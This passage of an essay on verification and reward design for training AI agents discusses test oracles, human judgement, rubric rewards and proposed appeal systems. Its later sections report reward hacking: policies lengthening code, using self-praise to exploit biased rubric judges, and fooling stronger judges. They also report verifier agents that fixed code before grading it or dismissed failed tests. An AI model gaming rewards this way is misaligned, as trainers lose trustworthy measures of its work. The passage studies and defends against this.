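| Make a program faster | A certificate can show that its outputs are unchanged | The gain in speed, which needs measuring |
| Prove a theorem | The formal statement is true | Whether it is the intended statement |
| Fix a reported bug | The patch meets whatever part of the request someone has formalised | The rest of the request |
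| Write a market report | The totals add up | Whether the report is accurate and useful |

Proving that a problem has no solution often takes a different kind of evidence from proving that it has one. A valid timetable proves that the constraints can be met, and a program can check it in seconds. If an agent reports that no valid timetable exists, it should have to prove that too, or it could collect the reward by giving up. Solvers for logical constraints can produce such proofs, but the proofs can be extremely long.

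Namjoshi and Zuck list two kinds of software for which they have no general answer. The first is software meant to run indefinitely, such as operating systems and control programs, which never produces a final output to certify. The second is software for tasks with an imprecise or incomplete specification. These tasks include much of what people ask AI agents to do, because some of the intent behind such requests cannot be formalised.

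A certificate covers only the output, so side effects need separate treatment. For some tasks, trainers can avoid this problem by limiting what the agent can do. For example, an agent that arranges appointments could return only a proposed timetable, with no access to the calendar. A checker would confirm that the timetable meets the constraints, and a separate, trusted program would make the bookings. An agent that has to explore a live system cannot work this way, so its verifier still has to check the frame condition.

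## Human judgement and requirements nobody wrote down

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a program meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification describes what people need. A proof checker does only verification, so someone who knows the original problem has to check whether the formal statement captures it. Nobody has written a specification for many of the tasks people give AI agents, so trainers have to rely on somebody's judgement to reward good work.

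### Does a correct answer exist?

Barr and colleagues define a ground-truth oracle, *G*, that always gives the "right answer" (the quotation marks are theirs). They add that one could treat human judgement as the ground truth, which would make correctness "a subjective human assessment". Only some tasks have a standard other than human judgement for an oracle to match.

In a payroll program, contracts and tax rules fix nearly every answer, and an accountant can recompute any of them, but the rules have gaps. Suppose an employee on 20 dollars an hour works from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m., a public holiday begins at midnight, and the contract promises double pay for "holiday shifts". The pay is 160 dollars if the whole shift counts toward the day it starts, and 240 dollars if each hour counts toward its own day. No test can show which is right until the employer or a court decides. After that, there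 is a correct answer that a program can check.

A request for a bakery's web page has many good answers. The order button has to work, but much of the rest depends on the owner's taste, and the owner may not know they want a less formal page until they see a formal one. *The Verification Horizon* likewise says that people making requests to coding agents often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample shows what they left out. The owner's reaction can serve as *G*, but it may change after a few designs, and another owner would react differently.

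Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job and start a business. A checker could catch a wrong tax rate in the reply, but the recommendation is harder to judge because the outcome may take years to emerge and depends partly on luck. The user's reaction is also an unreliable guide, since people often like advice that agrees with them. Two careful advisers who know the same facts may disagree, and there may be no further fact that makes one of them right.

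A tester can reject advice with a false tax rate even if more than one recommendation could be correct, but a reward may have to rank two replies with no obvious mistakes.

### People as oracles

Testing researchers use the term "human oracle cost" for the effort of writing oracles and judging outputs by hand. One way to reduce this effort is to give people less to judge. Test generators tend to produce long sequences of operations, most of them irrelevant to the test's purpose, and several tools delete the irrelevant ones.

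Another way is to make each case easier to understand. A generator may fill a name field with random characters, and the tester then has to work out what the program should do with them. Barr and colleagues describe a study in which Afshan and colleagues used a simple language model to steer generated text towards strings that resemble real words. People judged the resulting tests faster and more accurately. Other researchers took realistic inputs from web pages or copied the way programmers normally use the software. However, realistic inputs may miss some kinds of fault that strange ones are good at exposing.

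People also make many mistakes. Staats and colleagues studied a tool that infers likely rules from a program's runs, such as "this value is never negative". People who judged whether the rules were correct misclassified half of the incorrect ones. The volunteers who judged assertions for Jahangirova and colleagues did no better than guessing. Both experiments used abstract statements about code, which are probably harder to judge than a program's output, so neither gives a general error rate for human testers.

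Pastore and colleagues found that paying many strangers to judge tests can work, but only if the question is clear and the documentation is good enough to tell correct behaviour from incorrect. Adding more people does not help if they don't know what the program is for.

Kaner concludes that every oracle is a heuristic, a decision rule that is useful but sometimes wrong. In one of his examples, a test fails if a network printer doesn't produce a page within a minute. Another computer has just sent the printer a long document, so the page comes late and the test fails, although the printer is working correctly. A person at the printer would probably realise this, but the automated test checks only whether the page arrived in time.

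James Bach and Michael Bolton list eight kinds of consistency that testers look for, including consistency with the product's past behaviour, its documentation, its purpose and its users' expectations. Kaner finds the list helpful for explaining why a bug matters but nearly useless for automated testing. In exam after exam, his students recited the list but could not turn it into a check that a computer could run.

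A trainer can now ask a language model whether a web page is consistent with what users would expect and get a score within seconds, but the score is still a heuristic in Kaner's sense.

Asking experts for exact rules may not solve the problem. Kaner describes experiments from Lee Brooks's laboratory in which people sorted things into categories and explained each choice. The rules they gave did not predict their other choices well. Those choices depended more on similarity to examples they had seen. If experts judge web pages or advice in the same way, their written criteria will leave out some of what they use.

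### Turning judgement into a reward

Trainers have several ways to get a reward from human judgement, and each resembles something testers already do.

| Source of reward | Closest practice in testing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | A person compares outputs | People judge a sample, and a reward model has to guess the rest |
| Written rubric | A checklist for testers | It omits whatever nobody thought to list |
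| Model as judge | Hiring outside testers | The judge may not know what the output is for |
| User behaviour | Complaints after release | Users overlook faults and seldom report success |

Human preferences are useful because people can choose the better of two outputs without explaining why. But a reward model trained on their choices is reliable only for outputs like those they compared. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that optimising a policy against such a model eventually lowers the policy's score under a more trusted reward model.

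A rubric makes the criteria explicit. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}.$$

Negative weights are for things the answer should avoid. Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller gives 5 points for stating the maximum dose, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and −2 for inventing a drug interaction, with totals rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that states only the dose and invents nothing scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. An answer that covers both topics but invents an interaction scores 8/10 = 0.8. The answer with the invention gets the higher reward even though the judge applied the rubric correctly, so a more accurate judge would not fix the problem, which lies in the weights.

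### Rubrics, users and agents as verifiers

The Qwen Team tested several of these rewards on coding agents. For web design, they gave a model judge the source code, screenshots and a checklist averaging 26 items. On 671 tasks, the judge's ranking of eight models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, depending on the judge, but the judge agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Those comparisons probably allowed ties, since guessing between two pages would otherwise be right half the time. This second measure matters more for training, because GRPO compares individual attempts at the same task.

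When the team used judges of this kind as rewards, the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that operates the page. A model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, a browser carries them out, and the judge scores recordings of the result. With this reward, test scores were higher and code length stayed stable. The judge credits a menu only if the recordings show it opening, so extra code alone doesn't raise the score. The team acknowledge that both kinds of judge still miss what they call "polish", such as whether an animation feels natural.

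They also used senior engineers' reactions to a coding assistant in 125,528 recorded sessions. Another model labelled each reply as positive, neutral or negative, and recorded whether it was fair, because users sometimes reject work that followed their instructions. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive. This fits Bolton's view that people can recognise problems but can't certify correctness. The neutral 76.6% are hard to interpret, because an engineer who moves on to the next request may be satisfied or may have missed a bug.

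A model trained only to imitate the sessions solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Training it to also avoid responses the engineers had rejected raised this to 59.8%, and raised the score on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. The engineers' complaints therefore contained useful information. But SWE-bench Verified uses tests for grading, so its result is weaker evidence about requirements that only the engineers knew. Most users are also worse than senior engineers at spotting faulty code.

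When an agent had to write a whole software project from a description, the team used another agent as the verifier. The verifier turns the description into a checklist, tests the project and scores it. Early versions often read the code without running it, or tested single functions in a project that could not start. Some repaired the code before grading it, and others argued that a failed test did not matter. The team compared the scores with the results of running each original project's tests. Better instructions raised the share of tasks on which the verifier picked the best attempt from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding more rules lowered it to 59.6%.

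Fine-tuning on projects that this verifier had approved scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random selection of the same size. Fine-tuning on about twice as many projects, without filtering by the verifier, scored slightly higher, at 24.8. *The Verification Horizon* reports no reinforcement learning with this verifier, so it is unclear how long the verifier would remain reliable against a policy that learned which failures it overlooks.

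### Exploiting the judge and exploiting the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured failures of verification and validation separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, and one language model judged each answer against a rubric. Three stronger models then checked the judge's verdicts.

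With a weak judge, the policy increasingly earned credit it did not deserve. Early in medical training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit, weighted by importance. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges mistakenly accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied a required claim, or covered the right topic without making the required statement.

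The rubric was still incomplete when the strong judge used it. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training had made the answers 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

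A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on accuracy or on leaving something out. It is hard to list everything an answer should not contain, for much the same reason that it is hard to write a frame condition. But the evidence is only correlational, and the models that judged without a rubric may have their own biases, such as a dislike of long answers. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the strong judge kept improving. Whether training helped therefore depends partly on which standard one accepts.

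Not every bias in a judge leads to exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus for features such as self-praise or particular words. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight training runs, starting 68 to 478 steps into training. Exploitation began sooner when the favoured feature already tended to occur in good answers. In one medical run, self-praise came to dominate and the policy's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bias raised it to 47.4.

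Some remedies address the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* repairs defects before training. A method by Yang and colleagues drops some criteria at random at each step, so that the policy never trains twice on the same rubric. This makes it harder for the policy to fit the exact wording, but it cannot supply a criterion that nobody wrote. Better information for the rubric writers also helps. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the writers had reference answers and 32.0 when they did not.

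### Asking someone who knows

A tester who finds the gap in the payroll contract can stop and ask the employer, but during training the verifier has to give every rollout a reward. This is the main reason to think the comparison between testing and training fails for unwritten requirements. If the verifier happens to assign each shift to the day it starts, every rollout that pays 240 dollars fails, and nobody learns that the contract was unclear. If one in a hundred rollouts involved an unclear case in a run of 128,000, the length of the arithmetic runs, the verifier would score 1,280 of them without anyone knowing they were unclear, and the policy would apply what it learned from them for every user.

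Ordinary software development has much the same problem. MacIver points out in *(Some of) my problems with correctness research* that most software "does not have any specification to speak of". Requirements engineering, the work of finding out what software should do, exists because of this gap. A programmer who meets an unclear case may well simply choose an interpretation, and an automated test will then enforce it every time it runs. MacIver proposes that developers write the oracles, since somebody has to find out what the program is for and developers are already used to writing tests. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) recommends that when a model fails a requirement, its developers consider whether to change the requirement.

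Trainers can borrow these habits. A verifier could set unclear rollouts aside, just as an oracle may return no verdict, and the trainers could ask someone about a sample of them. The objection is therefore strongest when the verifier must always return a number, which is how teams often run training. The difference in scale remains, because a person can answer only a small share of the questions that come up during a training run.

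The agent could also learn to ask. Suppose it considers both readings of the contract equally likely. If the verifier rewards only the right amount, guessing earns 0.5 on average and asking a question earns nothing, so training teaches the agent to guess. Now suppose the agent can get an answer at a cost of 0.1. Asking then earns 0.9. In general, if the agent's best guess is right with probability $p$ and a question costs $c$, asking is better whenever

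$$p<1-c.$$

Asking users questions could prevent misunderstandings, which accounted for 21.1% of the complaints in the Qwen Team's sessions. In training, though, a simulated user would normally answer the questions, and it can supply only requirements that the trainers have given it or that it makes up. Such training could still teach an agent when to ask, and real users could then supply the missing requirements. That would work well for payroll and fairly well for web pages. It would help less with advice, because a user who asks whether to change careers may not know what a good answer would be.

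### Reward hacking as a problem of institutional design

Another view is that reward hacking is mainly a problem of institutional design. A policy that exploits a verifier has found a real maximum of the reward its trainers set, and they cannot foresee every such maximum. On this view, trainers should stop looking for a perfect verifier and build something like a legal system, which can reach reasonable decisions even though every part of it is fallible.

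The policy could appeal if, for example, a file it needs is missing. It would report the problem with evidence that another program can check, instead of having to cheat to earn any reward. A separate judge with more time would rule on the appeal and pass difficult cases to people. The system would keep a record of earlier exploits, reward the policy separately for reporting its own shortcuts, and audit some rollouts at random.

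Appeals could become an excuse for avoiding hard tasks. To discourage this, the policy would state a probability $q$ that its appeal will succeed and receive the score $-(q-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

$$-(q-p)^2-p(1-p),$$

which is highest when $q=p$. This rewards honest estimates but does not ensure useful appeals. A policy can get the maximum score of zero by filing hopeless appeals with $q=0$, or avoid any penalty by never appealing. Trainers would also need to include tasks they know to be impossible and check whether the policy reports them.

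These ideas are most convincing when somebody has information that the verifier lacks. For example, an employer's ruling on one holiday shift can settle every similar shift for the rest of training. Parts of the system also have some experimental support, including the Qwen Team's results with an updated monitor. Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs, and according to Gupta and Joshi, it flagged all six runs in which hacking occurred.

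Appeals to a stronger judge can fail too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy trained against judges that reason before they decide went on to fool the stronger judge meant to measure its true quality. Adding more judges gives limited protection when their errors are correlated. Human time is also scarce. If 5% of 128,000 rollouts were appealed to a person and each appeal took ten minutes, the work would take about 1,070 hours. Precedents would save time only on cases that resemble earlier ones.

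The three tasks show where better institutions would help. Someone appealing a judgement on the payroll contract can quote the unclear clause, and someone appealing one on the bakery's web page can include a recording of the order button working. If the complaint is that the judge has poor taste, the owner is the best person to decide the appeal. For career advice, there may be nobody who knows the answer. The people at the top of the system could still issue a ruling, but they would be applying the company's choice of what to recommend to users who had no part in making it. It may be better to reward the parts of the reply that someone can check, such as the tax rate, and leave the recommendation out of the reward.
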